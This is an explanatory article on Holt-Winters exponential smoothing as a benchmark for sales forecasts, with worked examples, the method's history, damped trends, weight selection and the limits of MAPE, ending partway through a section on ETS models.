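# Holt-Winters exponential smoothing as a benchmark for sales forecasts, and the limits of mean absolute percentage error

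## Sales series, forecasts and the need for a baseline

Sales forecasting means estimating how much of a product or group of products customers will buy in the coming weeks or months. Firms use the estimates to decide how much to make or order, and when. Many forecasts use only the product's own past sales. Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, which two researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology developed between 1957 and 1960, is one of the best-known methods for making such forecasts. It estimates the current level of sales, how fast that level is changing, and how much sales in each season usually differ from it. It updates these estimates whenever a new sales figure arrives, then projects them forward. Researchers who propose a new forecasting method often compare it with Holt-Winters, and they often score the comparison by mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size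 of the forecast errors, each expressed as a percentage of actual sales. Both Holt-Winters and MAPE work badly on some kinds of sales data.

### The parts of a sales series

A sales series records the sales of one product, or one group of products, at regular intervals. *Time plots*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's online textbook on OTexts, shows an example of such a series, the monthly sales of antidiabetic drugs in Australia. Sales rise over the years. They also follow a yearly pattern, because a government subsidy scheme makes it worthwhile for patients to stockpile drugs at the end of the calendar year, and sales drop suddenly at the start of the next.

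Forecasters split such a series into parts. The level is current sales with seasonal effects removed, and the trend is the change in the level from one period to the next. The seasonal factor is the usual ratio of a month's sales to the level. In a made-up example, the level of drug sales is $10 million a month, so a month with a seasonal factor of 0.8 should bring in about $8 million. If it brings in $8.3 million, the extra $0.3 million is random variation, the part that no regular pattern explains.

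The seasonal swings in the drug series widen as the level rises, so a ratio describes them better than a fixed dollar amount. When the swings stay the same size at every level, forecasters express the seasonal factor as a difference and add it.

A simple way to find seasonal factors is to divide the average for each calendar month by the average for all months. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, in *Demand forecasting for executives and professionals*, do this with monthly US retail sales from 1992 to 2022, which are highest in December and lowest in January. Dividing the sales by the factors makes the 2008 recession and the lockdowns of April 2020 much easier to see. But a seasonal pattern reappears in the later years of the adjusted figures, because the factors stayed fixed while the pattern changed.

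The parts of a series drift, so a forecaster has to decide how quickly the estimates should follow. *Time series decomposition*, a chapter in the same textbook, illustrates the problem with two artificial series made from identical random draws. In one, each draw is a temporary disturbance around a steady level of about 500 units, and the best forecast is the long-run average. In the other, each draw shifts the level itself, and the best forecast is the latest figure. Real sales mostly fall between the two.

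### Forecast origin, horizon and test period

Every forecast has a forecast origin, the last period whose sales the forecaster knows, and a horizon, the number of periods ahead being forecast. If drug sales are known up to the end of June, a forecast for September has a horizon of three months. The horizon matters when comparing methods because a method can be good at one horizon and poor at another. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that recent ups and downs may dominate a forecast one step ahead, while trend and season may matter most 400 steps ahead.

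Forecasters withhold the end of a series so that they can compare methods without waiting several years for new data. They fit each method to the earlier data and use the later data, the test period, only for scoring. The simplest design has a fixed origin, meaning that all forecasts are made at the end of the fitting data. On a single series this gives each method only one forecast for each horizon, and the result may depend on what happened in the test period, such as a Christmas season.

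The usual solution is a rolling origin, in which the forecaster makes a forecast, moves the origin forward one period, adds the new sales figure, and forecasts again. Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, tested his method this way on 84 months of sales of a cooking utensil. He used the first 36 months for initial estimates and then worked through the remaining 48 one at a time, "pretending that the future was unknown". This is close to how a firm would use the method, but it covers several years in one calculation.

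Test data can easily leak into the forecasts, for example when someone calculates the seasonal factors from the whole series before setting aside the test period. Hewamalage and colleagues list smoothing or decomposing a series before splitting it among the common causes of this leakage.

### Forecast errors and the trouble with units

The forecast error is the actual, meaning the sales figure that occurred, minus the forecast:

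error = y − ŷ

where y is the actual and ŷ the forecast. If a shop forecasts 100 kettles and sells 120, the error is +20, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Winters defined it this way. Kolassa and his co-authors subtract in the other order in their chapter *Error measures*, as plenty of practitioners do, and anyone reading a report of "positive bias" should check which convention it follows. The convention stops mattering once the signs are gone, and the average of the errors without their signs is the mean absolute error.

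The mean absolute error works well for comparing methods on one series. If one method misses by 15 units on average and another by 10, the second did better. But an average error of 15 units means little by itself, because it is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 units a month and poor for one that sells 30.

Averaging across products is worse. Take one product that sells about 2,000 a month and another that sells about 30. Method A misses the first by 100 units and the second by 15, an average of 57.5. Method B misses them by 80 and 30, an average of 55. Method B wins, even though its typical miss on the slow seller is as large as the product's entire sales. The fast seller has decided the result almost alone, and a firm may care just as much about the slow one. (If one product sells by the litre and the other by the dozen, the average does not even have a meaning.)

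Scores that compare methods across many products therefore scale the errors first. MAPE divides each error by the actual sales figure for the same period, which is the most obvious choice but causes most of its problems.

### The naive forecasts

Whether a percentage error is good depends on how predictable the sales are, so an error of 5% might be good for one series and poor for another. Forecasters therefore usually compare a new method with a baseline, a simple and established method run on the same test period. The new method must beat the baseline to justify its use.

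The simplest baseline in common use is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known figure over the whole horizon. It is the best possible forecast for a series whose level wanders at random. Hewamalage and colleagues note that any method that beats it on such a series does so by chance.

On a seasonal series, the naive forecast makes predictable errors. Made at the end of December, it would carry the Australian stockpiling peak into the slump that follows. The seasonal naive forecast avoids this by repeating the sales of the same season one cycle earlier, so the forecast for January is the previous January's figure. However, it ignores trend, so if sales have grown by 10% over the year, its forecasts will be about 9% too low. It also repeats the effects of one-off events, such as a promotion or an empty shelf the previous January.

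Holt-Winters estimates both trend and seasonality and averages over several years of random variation, so it is a harder baseline to beat on series with a steady pattern. This is the main argument for using it.

Armstrong's *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) treats testing against reasonable alternatives as the basis of forecast evaluation. Hewamalage and colleagues, however, report regularly finding papers at leading machine learning conferences with inadequate benchmarks, such as non-seasonal methods on seasonal series. Readers cannot rely on charts to judge forecasts either. A naive forecast with a rolling origin is the actual series shifted by one period, so on a plot it seems to follow the sales line closely. Readers notice the small horizontal gap and overlook the vertical one, which is the error.

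*Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter on simple methods by Kolassa and his co-authors, cites a 2014 study in which Morlidge found that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no better than the naive forecast.

In a Canadian study, *Optimizing ARDL Models for Retail Sales Forecasting and Fair Pricing*, Rittikar (2026) built a model that links food prices to total monthly retail sales. It predicts each month's sales from sales in the two preceding months and the price of one food, such as eggs or milk; a second version uses the prices of five foods. Rittikar fitted both versions on data from January 2017 to February 2023, then tested them on the next 18 months alongside four methods that use only past sales. Two of those were ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts from recent values and recent errors, and its seasonal version, SARIMA.

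| Method | MAPE over 18 test months |
|---|---|
| Naive (last known figure) | 0.68% |
| SARIMA | 0.77% |
| ARIMA | 0.97% |
| Seasonal naive | 1.36% |
| Price model, one food | 3.50% |
| Price model, five foods | 4.92% |

The model's 3.50% error is about five times that of a naive forecast, which just repeats an old number. The model would look accurate without the other rows for comparison. Rittikar accepts this and defends the model as a way to study prices, which a naive forecast cannot do.

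The size of the gap deserves some caution. The price models ran on their own earlier predictions through the test period, and Rittikar does not state whether the naive forecast stayed fixed or was updated with each new month's figure. If it was updated, it had a horizon of one month against the price models' eighteen, which accounts for part of its lead. The order of the two naive forecasts is also odd for retail sales, because the fall after December should make a forecast that repeats last month very inaccurate. The most likely explanation is that the figures were already seasonally adjusted. A national total is also about as smooth as sales data get, and no method would come near 0.68% on a single product in a single shop.

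### Intermittent demand

Many products sell nothing in most weeks. Forecasters use the term intermittent demand for sales that are zero in many periods. It is common among spare parts and slow-selling products in large shops, and Kolassa and his co-authors argue in *Count data and intermittent demand* that it is spreading. Cheap data storage lets firms record sales by the day or hour, and a product that sells steadily by the week may show mostly zeros by the hour. Wider product ranges also spread the same customers over more items. Some zeros reflect an empty shelf rather than a lack of demand, and the sales record doesn't distinguish the two.

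Running averages, the basis of Holt-Winters, suit such series badly. Suppose the forecast is 0.2 units a week and each new figure gets a weight of 0.1. A sale of one unit raises the forecast to 0.28, and ten weeks without sales then lower it to about 0.10. If a few customers buy the item whenever they run out, the forecast should rise during the gap, because a long gap makes the next order more likely. If many customers buy it rarely and independently, the forecast should not change. The forecast also peaks just after a sale, which is when firms reorder, so they end up with too much stock.

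The standard method for intermittent series, in which many periods have no sales, was published by Croston in 1972. It smooths the size of the sales and the gaps between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap. Seasonal patterns are hard to detect among so many zeros. Beating Holt-Winters on intermittent series is therefore weak evidence for a new method. MAPE is also undefined for periods with no sales, because it divides the error by actual sales.

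### Where Holt-Winters came from

*Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) traces the method to Robert G. Brown, a US Navy analyst who used a form of it in 1944 to track submarines. It was built into a mechanical device that calculated where to aim depth charges. In the 1950s Brown adapted the method to forecast demand for Navy spare parts, where it needed far less stored data than ordinary moving averages.

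Charles C. Holt, working independently of Brown and funded by the US Office of Naval Research, developed a similar treatment of trend but an entirely different treatment of seasonality. Holt (2004) recalled in a short memoir that he was motivated by the widespread need for a workable way to forecast sales of individual products. He described the method in a 1957 report to the Office. People cited the report for decades before it first appeared in a journal, the *International Journal of Forecasting*, as *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004).

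The method became widely known through Peter Winters's 1960 paper, which tried it on real sales data, and it now carries his name as well as Holt's. Winters had in mind firms that ran their stock control or production schedules by fixed rules, often for tens of thousands of products, and needed a new forecast for each product every month or week. At that scale, forecasts had to be quick, cheap and simple enough to calculate by hand or on a computer of the time, such as the IBM 650 that Winters used.

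Winters left prices, advertising, competitors and the state of the economy out of his method. A model that used them might explain sales better, but someone would have to build a new one for each application. His method needs only the latest sales figure and, for a monthly series, fourteen stored numbers per product: the level, the trend and twelve seasonal factors.

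## How Holt-Winters turns past sales into a forecast

When a new monthly sales figure arrives, Holt-Winters revises three of its fourteen stored numbers: the level, the trend, and the seasonal factor for the month just ended. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and one calculated from the latest sales. The method is easiest to follow if we start, as Winters did, with a product that has no trend or season, and add them afterwards.

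### Simple exponential smoothing

Suppose a product sells roughly the same amount every month, apart from random variation. The forecaster then needs to estimate only the level, L. Simple exponential smoothing revises it after each month:

Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₁

yₜ is actual sales in month t, Lₜ₋₁ is the previous month's estimate of the level, and α (alpha) is a smoothing weight between 0 and 1. If the old level is 100, α is 0.2 and the month's sales are 110, the new level is 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 100 = 102. The forecast for every later month is 102.

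The old level was itself an average of earlier sales and a still older level. Writing it out in full gives

Lₜ = αyₜ + α(1 − α)yₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)²Lₜ₋₂

and doing the same for every earlier month gives

Lₜ = αyₜ + α(1 − α)yₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²yₜ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ᵗL₀

where L₀ is the starting level. With α at 0.2, the latest month gets a weight of 0.2, the month before it 0.16, and the months before that 0.128 and 0.102. Each weight is 80% of the one after it in time, so the weights shrink geometrically, and "exponential" refers to this pattern. The influence of the starting level shrinks too, to about 7% after a year and 0.03% after three. The forecast therefore depends on the whole sales history, although the forecaster stores only one number.

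A small α suits a level that changes slowly, because it gives older sales more weight in the average. With a large α, the estimated level follows quick changes, but Goodwin (2010), in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*, warns that it may also overreact to freak sales figures.

### Adding the trend

Simple smoothing lags behind growing sales. If sales rise by 2 units every month and α is 0.2, the forecasts for the next month eventually settle at 10 units too low, which is the monthly growth divided by α. A larger α would reduce the lag but make the forecasts respond more to random variation.

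Holt dealt with this by estimating the growth separately, as a trend T, and adding it to the old level before averaging:

Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁)

Tₜ = β(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)Tₜ₋₁

ŷₜ₊ₕ = Lₜ + hTₜ

The weight β (beta) sets how fast the trend responds to changes in the level. The horizon is h, so a forecast three months ahead adds three months of trend to the level. The trend equation uses the latest change in the level rather than the latest change in sales, which is often mostly random variation.

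Holt's 1957 report also covered trends that grow by a ratio, such as 2% a month. Winters preferred a trend in units per period, which he considered more generally useful when sales change in both the short run and the long run. Ratio trends are risky over long horizons because growth of 2% a month doubles sales in three years. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos leave them out of their textbook's list of methods (OTexts, *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*) because they tend to forecast poorly.

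### Adding the seasonal factors

For a seasonal product, Holt-Winters uses one factor, S, for each of the m periods in the cycle, where m is 12 for monthly data and 4 for quarterly data. The factor is a ratio to the level in the multiplicative version and a difference from the level in the additive version.

| | Multiplicative version | Additive version |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Lₜ = α(yₜ ÷ Sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁) | Lₜ = α(yₜ − Sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁) |
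| Trend | Tₜ = β(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)Tₜ₋₁ | Tₜ = β(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)Tₜ₋₁ |
| Seasonal factor | Sₜ = γ(yₜ ÷ Lₜ) + (1 − γ)Sₜ₋ₘ | Sₜ = γ(yₜ − Lₜ) + (1 − γ)Sₜ₋ₘ |
| Forecast | ŷₜ₊ₕ = (Lₜ + hTₜ) × Sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ | ŷₜ₊ₕ = Lₜ + hTₜ + Sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ |

The level equation is Holt's, except that it first removes the seasonal effect by dividing the new sales figure by the factor for the same season a year earlier. If December's factor is 1.3 and December sales are 130, seasonally adjusted sales are 100. The weight γ (gamma) sets how fast the factors respond to new sales. Forecasts more than one cycle ahead reuse the same m factors.

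The method updates the level every period but each seasonal factor only once a cycle, so a poor starting factor distorts the forecasts for longer than a poor starting level. With quarterly data, an α of 0.2 and a γ of 0.3, the starting level keeps roughly 1% of its weight after five years, while a starting factor keeps about 17%.

Winters also showed why a seasonal method needs a trend term. If monthly sales are growing and the method has no trend term, the twelve seasonal factors soon add up to more than 12 because they absorb growth that the trend term should capture.

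### A year of quarterly sales

Take a made-up product with a level of 100, a trend of 2 and seasonal factors of 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.3 for the four quarters. The weights are 0.2 for the level, 0.1 for the trend and 0.3 for the seasonal factors. (In practice, software usually picks the weights that would have forecast past sales best and works out starting values from the early part of the series.)

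The forecast for the first quarter is (100 + 2) × 0.8 = 81.6. Actual sales turn out to be 90, and the updates in the multiplicative version are:

- Level: 0.2 × (90 ÷ 0.8) + 0.8 × (100 + 2) = 22.5 + 81.6 = 104.1
- Trend: 0.1 × (104.1 − 100) + 0.9 × 2 = 0.41 + 1.8 = 2.21
- Seasonal factor: 0.3 × (90 ÷ 104.1) + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.259 + 0.56 = 0.819

(The 81.6 in the level calculation matches the forecast only by coincidence, because 1 − α and the seasonal factor both happen to be 0.8.)

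The forecast for the second quarter is therefore (104.1 + 2.21) × 1.0 = 106.3. The table shows the calculation for the whole year, with sales of 104, 99 and 140 in the remaining quarters. Its last three columns show the estimates after each update.

| Quarter | Forecast | Actual | Error | Level | Trend | Seasonal factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6 | 90 | +8.4 | 104.1 | 2.21 | 0.819 |
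| 2 | 106.3 | 104 | −2.3 | 105.8 | 2.16 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 99 | +1.8 | 108.4 | 2.20 | 0.904 |
| 4 | 143.8 | 140 | −3.8 | 110.0 | 2.15 | 1.292 |

The update made the second-quarter forecast worse. A forecast made at the end of the previous year would have been (100 + 2 × 2) × 1.0 = 104, which matches actual sales. The strong first quarter raised the forecast to 106.3, because the method always treats part of a surprise as a lasting change. If the first-quarter rise had lasted, the update would have improved the forecast.

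Each quarter's forecast for the following year uses the last level and trend and that quarter's latest seasonal factor. The figures come from unrounded estimates.

| Quarter | Level plus trend | Seasonal factor | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112.2 | 0.819 | 91.9 |
| 2 | 114.3 | 0.995 | 113.7 |
| 3 | 116.5 | 0.904 | 105.3 |
| 4 | 118.6 | 1.292 | 153.2 |

The four factors started the year with a sum of 4 and ended it with a sum of 4.01 because each update changes only one factor. *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure* (Chatfield, 1978) advises rescaling the factors after every cycle so that they average 1 (or, in the additive version, sum to zero). But rescaling only the factors changes the forecasts. Gardner reports a 1998 analysis by Lawton which found that, in the additive version, this common practice biases the forecasts unless the forecaster repeats it every period. Making the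 opposite change to the other estimates keeps every forecast the same. In the example, that means dividing each factor by 1.0025 and multiplying the level and trend by 1.0025. Rescaling is useful mainly to someone who wants to read the level or the factors themselves.

### When each version fits

The multiplicative version suits seasonal swings that are proportional to the level, and the additive version suits swings of constant size. Winters thought proportional swings were more common. At a level of 100, a seasonal factor of 1.3 and a seasonal difference of +30 both give a forecast of 130. If the level doubles, the multiplicative forecast is 260 and the additive one 230.

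When a series has little trend and small seasonal swings, the choice between the additive and multiplicative versions makes little difference. Nau makes this point about seasonal adjustment in general in *Slides on forecasting with inflation seasonal adjustment and Winters model*. Some series fit neither version. Among seven economic series, Chatfield found that the seasonal swings in Canadian manufacturing output grew as the level rose, while those in Canadian hourly earnings shrank. Automatic systems of the time usually applied the multiplicative version to every series.

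Another option is to take logarithms of the sales and use the additive version, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Chatfield cautions that this also makes the trend multiplicative.

The evidence suggests that the choice between the additive and multiplicative versions matters little on average. Gardner and McKenzie (1989), in *Seasonal Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trends*, compared the two on 60 seasonal series, using a form of the method with a weakened trend. The average MAPE was 13.8% for the multiplicative version and 13.9% for the additive one. They attributed the similar results to the data, in which few patterns were purely of one type and many series switched between seasonal and non-seasonal behaviour. The two versions can still differ greatly in accuracy on individual series.

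### Updates as corrections for the last error

The same updates can start from the old estimates and correct them for e, the error of the forecast made one period earlier. For the multiplicative version they become

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁ + α(e ÷ Sₜ₋ₘ)

Tₜ = Tₜ₋₁ + αβ(e ÷ Sₜ₋ₘ)

Sₜ = Sₜ₋ₘ + γ(1 − α)(e ÷ Lₜ)

In the additive version, the three corrections are αe, αβe and γ(1 − α)e. Gardner prefers this form because it is simpler and gives the same forecasts.

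In the worked example, the first quarter's error of 8.4 is 10.5 once the seasonal effect is removed (8.4 ÷ 0.8). Holt-Winters adds 20% of that, or 2.1, to the level, on top of its expected rise to 102. It adds only 2%, or 0.21, to the trend, because the trend's share is α times β, which is why the trend barely moved all year. When a forecast is exactly right, the level rises by the trend and nothing else changes.

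The equations also show what each weight does at its extremes:

| Weight | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|
| α (level) | The level follows a straight line from its starting value, and the trend never changes | The level jumps to the latest sales with the season removed |
| β (trend) | The trend keeps its starting value | The trend equals the latest change in the level |
| γ (seasonal factors) | The factors keep their starting values | Each factor becomes its season's latest ratio to the level (or difference from it) |

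The effect of one weight can also depend on another. When α is 1, the whole error goes into the level, so the seasonal factors never change, whatever γ is. When α is 0, β has no effect.

Both baselines from the previous section are special cases of Holt-Winters. With α at 1, β at 0, no starting trend and all seasonal factors at 1, it gives the naive forecast. With α at 0, γ at 1 and no starting trend, it gives the seasonal naive forecast, because the level stays constant and each seasonal factor is last year's sales for the same season divided by that level. Multiplying the level by the factor gives last year's sales.

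Setting γ to 0 freezes the seasonal factors at their starting values. It does not remove the seasonal pattern, though many statisticians thought it did. On a non-seasonal series, those starting factors are random variation. One of Chatfield's series, the number of British television licences, lost its seasonal pattern after four or five years. Chatfield set every factor to 1 and γ to 0, then re-estimated the other two weights, which cut the average squared error over the test period by more than half.

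Authors use different letters for the weights. Winters called the weights for the level, seasonal factors and trend A, B and C, in that order, and Chatfield called them α, β and γ. Some authors define a weight as one minus the value others use. Anyone copying weights from a publication should check its equations first.

### Two ways to update the seasonal factor

Software packages can produce slightly different Holt-Winters forecasts from the same data and weights, partly because they calculate the seasonal update differently. Winters divided the new sales figure by the new level, while Holt's 1957 report and many modern statistical versions divide it by the level expected before that figure arrived, Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁.

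In the worked example, Holt's form divides the first quarter's 90 units by 102 instead of 104.1. This raises the new factor from 0.819 to 0.825 and the forecast for the following year's first quarter from 91.9 to 92.5. Gardner cites an analysis by Koehler and colleagues that found only a small difference between the two forms when all three weights are below about 0.3.

R Documentation's *Holt-Winters Filtering*, the manual page for the function built into the statistical language R, gives Winters's form of the method. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook uses Holt's form in *7.3 Holt-Winters’ seasonal method*. According to van Zyl's *Source code for statsmodels.tsa.holtwinters*, the code in a version of the Python library statsmodels was written from that textbook and checked against its results. The two forms of the additive version are closely related. With α at 0.2, a γ of 0.3 in Winters's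 form gives exactly the same forecasts as a γ of 0.24 in Holt's. Forecasters who let each program choose its own weights should therefore see similar forecasts, but those who copy weights from one program to another may not.

### The damped trend

Holt-Winters extends the latest trend in a straight line for as long as the forecast runs. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, argued that this is reasonable only at short horizons, because real trends often fade or turn. They added a fourth number, φ (phi), usually between 0 and 1, and multiplied the trend by it wherever the trend appears. In the multiplicative version of Holt-Winters, the level, trend and forecast equations become

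Lₜ = α(yₜ ÷ Sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + φTₜ₋₁)

Tₜ = β(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)φTₜ₋₁

ŷₜ₊ₕ = (Lₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)Tₜ) × Sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ

Each further period adds less growth than the one before, and without the seasonal component, the forecast levels off at Lₜ + φTₜ ÷ (1 − φ). Setting φ = 1 gives ordinary Holt-Winters, and setting φ = 0 removes the trend.

Suppose the worked example ends with the same level of 110.0 and trend of 2.15, but φ is 0.9. The fourth-quarter forecast for the following year would fall only slightly, from 153.2 to 150.7. The forecast five years ahead would fall from 197.5 to 164.0. The multiplicative version widens this gap because it also multiplies the extra growth by the seasonal factor.

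*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) describes a statistical model in which the parameter φ is the probability that the current trend survives each period. If φ is 0.9, a trend of 2 units a quarter averages 1.8 units in the next quarter and 1.62 in the one after.

Their 1985 test used 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from a forecasting competition run by Makridakis and colleagues. They removed the seasonal pattern beforehand, so they tested Holt's trend method, with and without damping. The scores are average MAPEs.

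| Periods ahead | Straight-line trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |

Damping made little difference one period ahead but improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points 12 and 18 periods ahead. Across all horizons, the median error fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so much of the gain probably came from avoiding very large errors on some series.

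The 1989 study, which used the full seasonal method, found a bigger gain on its 60 series. At 18 months ahead, the average error was 32.7% for ordinary Holt-Winters and 23.7% with damping. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because Gardner and McKenzie took the figures for ordinary Holt-Winters from the competition's published results instead of running the method themselves. Their 1985 paper had shown that the competition's way of choosing starting values badly hurt Holt's method, which had an error of 48.3% at 18 periods with those values and 24.8% with better ones. The 1989 gap is also wide at one period ahead (8.9% against 6.2%), where damping should matter least.

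Damping helps most when trends are erratic. In the 1985 study, the fitting procedure set φ below 1 for only about 20% of the sampled yearly series, most of which had strong trends, but for more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones. Applying the same damping to every series would be a mistake. Lewandowski's commercial system, another competition entry, damped the trend in every series, and its long-range forecasts fell well below actual values where the trend was strong.

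## Fitting Holt-Winters to a series, and where it breaks down

Holt-Winters needs starting values for the level, trend and seasonal factors, and values for its three smoothing weights, before it can make a forecast. Bad choices can ruin the forecasts. Other failures come from the sales data and can't be fixed by changing the weights.

### Starting values

Winters calculated his starting values from the first two or three years of sales. Suppose a product's quarterly sales were 69, 88, 81 and 120 in its first year and 75, 96, 88 and 130 in its second. His procedure has six steps:

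1. Average each year's sales, which gives 89.5 and 97.25.
2. Divide the growth between the first and last averages by the number of periods between them. The starting trend is 7.75 ÷ 4 = 1.94 units a quarter.
3. Take the first year's average, 89.5, as the starting level.
4. Divide each quarter's sales by the level expected in that quarter. The first quarter falls 1.5 quarters before the middle of the year, so its level is 89.5 − 1.5 × 1.94 = 86.6 and its factor is 69 ÷ 86.6 = 0.797.
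5. Average the factors for the same quarter in different years: 0.796, 0.996, 0.896 and 1.298.
6. Rescale the factors so that they add up to 4: 0.799, 0.999, 0.899 and 1.303.

Forecasters call the last step normalising. Seasonal factors should move sales between quarters without changing the year's total. Before step 6 the factors average 0.996, so without that step the first year's forecasts would be about 0.4% too low.

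Hyndman, Akram and Archibald showed in *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models* (2007) that later drift in the seasonal factors corrupts the estimates but not the forecasts. A firm once asked Chatfield why its Holt-Winters forecasts were "blowing up". He found that nobody had plotted the data, that the program applied the multiplicative version to clearly additive sales, and that it never normalised the factors. Since drift alone cannot change the forecasts, the wrong version is the more likely cause.

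The starting level in step 3 is too high for a growing product, because the first year's average describes the middle of that year. Winters therefore went through the early years twice, first to calculate the starting values and then to update them month by month. He began scoring forecasts only after the second pass.

The warm-up matters most for the seasonal factors, because each one changes only once a year. After 36 months, a factor's starting value still has a weight of 22% if γ is 0.4, and 73% if γ is 0.1.

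Current software mostly estimates the starting values statistically. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Winters' Method* describes fitting a straight line to sales over time for the level and trend, then estimating the seasonal factors from what remains. The Holt-Winters function in statsmodels estimates starting values by default, and the library's ETS function chooses them together with the weights. This joint search can be large. Gardner counts 17 values to estimate for a monthly series with a damped trend, 13 of them starting values.

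It is unclear how much the choice of starting values matters. Chatfield compared his own, based on two years of data, with a simpler set that used one year and a trend of zero. On Belgian unemployment, the simpler set made the average squared error 55% worse over the fitting period and 41% better over the test period. He leaned towards the simpler set, which did somewhat better on average in the test periods. In a much larger comparison reported by Gardner, Makridakis and Hibon tried several kinds of starting values, including zeros, and found little difference in average accuracy. They used seasonally adjusted data, so their result does not cover the seasonal factors. It is also hard to reconcile with Gardner and McKenzie's finding that better starting values halved the error of Holt's method 18 periods ahead.

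### Choosing the weights

To choose the weights, the forecaster runs the method through past sales with different sets of weights and picks the set with the smallest sum of squared errors for forecasts one period ahead. This ignores longer horizons, but Winters found that a criterion covering three periods ahead gave about the same weights. Chatfield minimised absolute errors instead of squared ones, which also made virtually no difference.

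Winters tried all 216 combinations of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the three smoothing constants on the cooking-utensil series, then searched more finely around the best one. He scored each combination by the square root of its average squared error, in units. Sales averaged roughly 1,500 units a month. The table shows some of his results.

| α (level) | β (trend) | γ (seasonal factors) | Typical error, units |
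|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 479 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 487 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 494 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 518 |
| 1.0 | 0 | any | 738 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4,719 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20,850 |

The error is almost flat near its minimum of 479, so missing the best weights by 0.1 or 0.2 increases it only slightly. With weights far from the best ones, the error can exceed 13 times average sales. When β is 1, the method projects the entire latest change in the level forward as a trend, and when γ is high, the seasonal factors overreact as well. Each correction overshoots, leaving a larger error for the next one to correct. Hyndman and colleagues found that keeping all the weights between 0 and 1 does not always prevent this instability. According to Gardner, it usually occurs when weights are close to 0 or 1 or when the trend or seasonal weight is larger than the level weight. These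 conditions are only a warning sign, because Winters's best set also has a level weight below the other two.

Winters wanted to know whether a firm with thousands of products could use one set of weights for all of them. His best shared set was an α of 0.2, a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.4. Its error was 494 for the cooking utensil, 3% above the minimum, and it was 2% above the minimum for a can of paint and 17% above for the number of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. The best weights for the cellars were 0.4 for the level and 0 for the trend and seasonal pattern, probably because those two hardly changed and revising them gained nothing. Winters calculated all these errors on the same months he used to choose the weights, so the best sets look slightly more accurate than they would on new data.

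Chatfield's results are a reason not to share weights too freely among series. The best γ was 1.0 for four of his six seasonal series, which were economic statistics rather than product sales, while the "typical" value in the literature is about 0.3. He concluded that forecasters should estimate the weights from the data. Gardner sees no excuse for doing otherwise now that a spreadsheet can run the search, but he advises starting it from several points because the error can have more than one local minimum. He also cites a study of 261 telecommunications series in which re-estimating the weights at every forecast origin gave more accurate forecasts than estimating them once.

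Even with the best weights, successive forecast errors can be correlated, which makes part of the next error predictable. Chatfield corrected for this by adding a fraction of the latest error to the next forecast, with the fraction equal to the correlation between successive errors in the fitting period. If the correlation is 0.4 and the last forecast was 20 units too low, the next one goes up by 8. He tried this on the five series with significant correlations. It cut the mean squared error by an average of 23% on four of them and did slightly worse on the fifth. The benefit fades quickly at longer horizons. In this example, the correction two periods ahead is only 3.2 units.

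### The ETS models

Winters's equations produce a single forecast for each future period, with no estimate of how far sales might stray from it. ETS models add that estimate by treating actual sales as the forecast plus a random error with a known distribution.

OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* gives two models for each smoothing method, one with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors. Each model has a three-part label for its error, trend and season, in which A means additive, M multiplicative, N none and Ad a damped additive trend.

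| Model | Method |
|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | Simple exponential smoothing |
| ETS(A,A,N) | Holt's trend method |
| ETS(A,A,A) | Additive Holt-Winters |
| ETS(M,A,M) | Multiplicative Holt-Winters, errors proportional to the forecast |
| ETS(A,A,M) | Multiplicative Holt-Winters, errors of constant size |
| ETS(M,Ad,M) | Multiplicative Holt-Winters with a damped trend |

With ε for the random error, additive Holt-Winters becomes

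yₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁ + Sₜ₋ₘ + εₜ

and the usual multiplicative model is

yₜ = (Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁) × Sₜ₋ₘ × (1 + εₜ)

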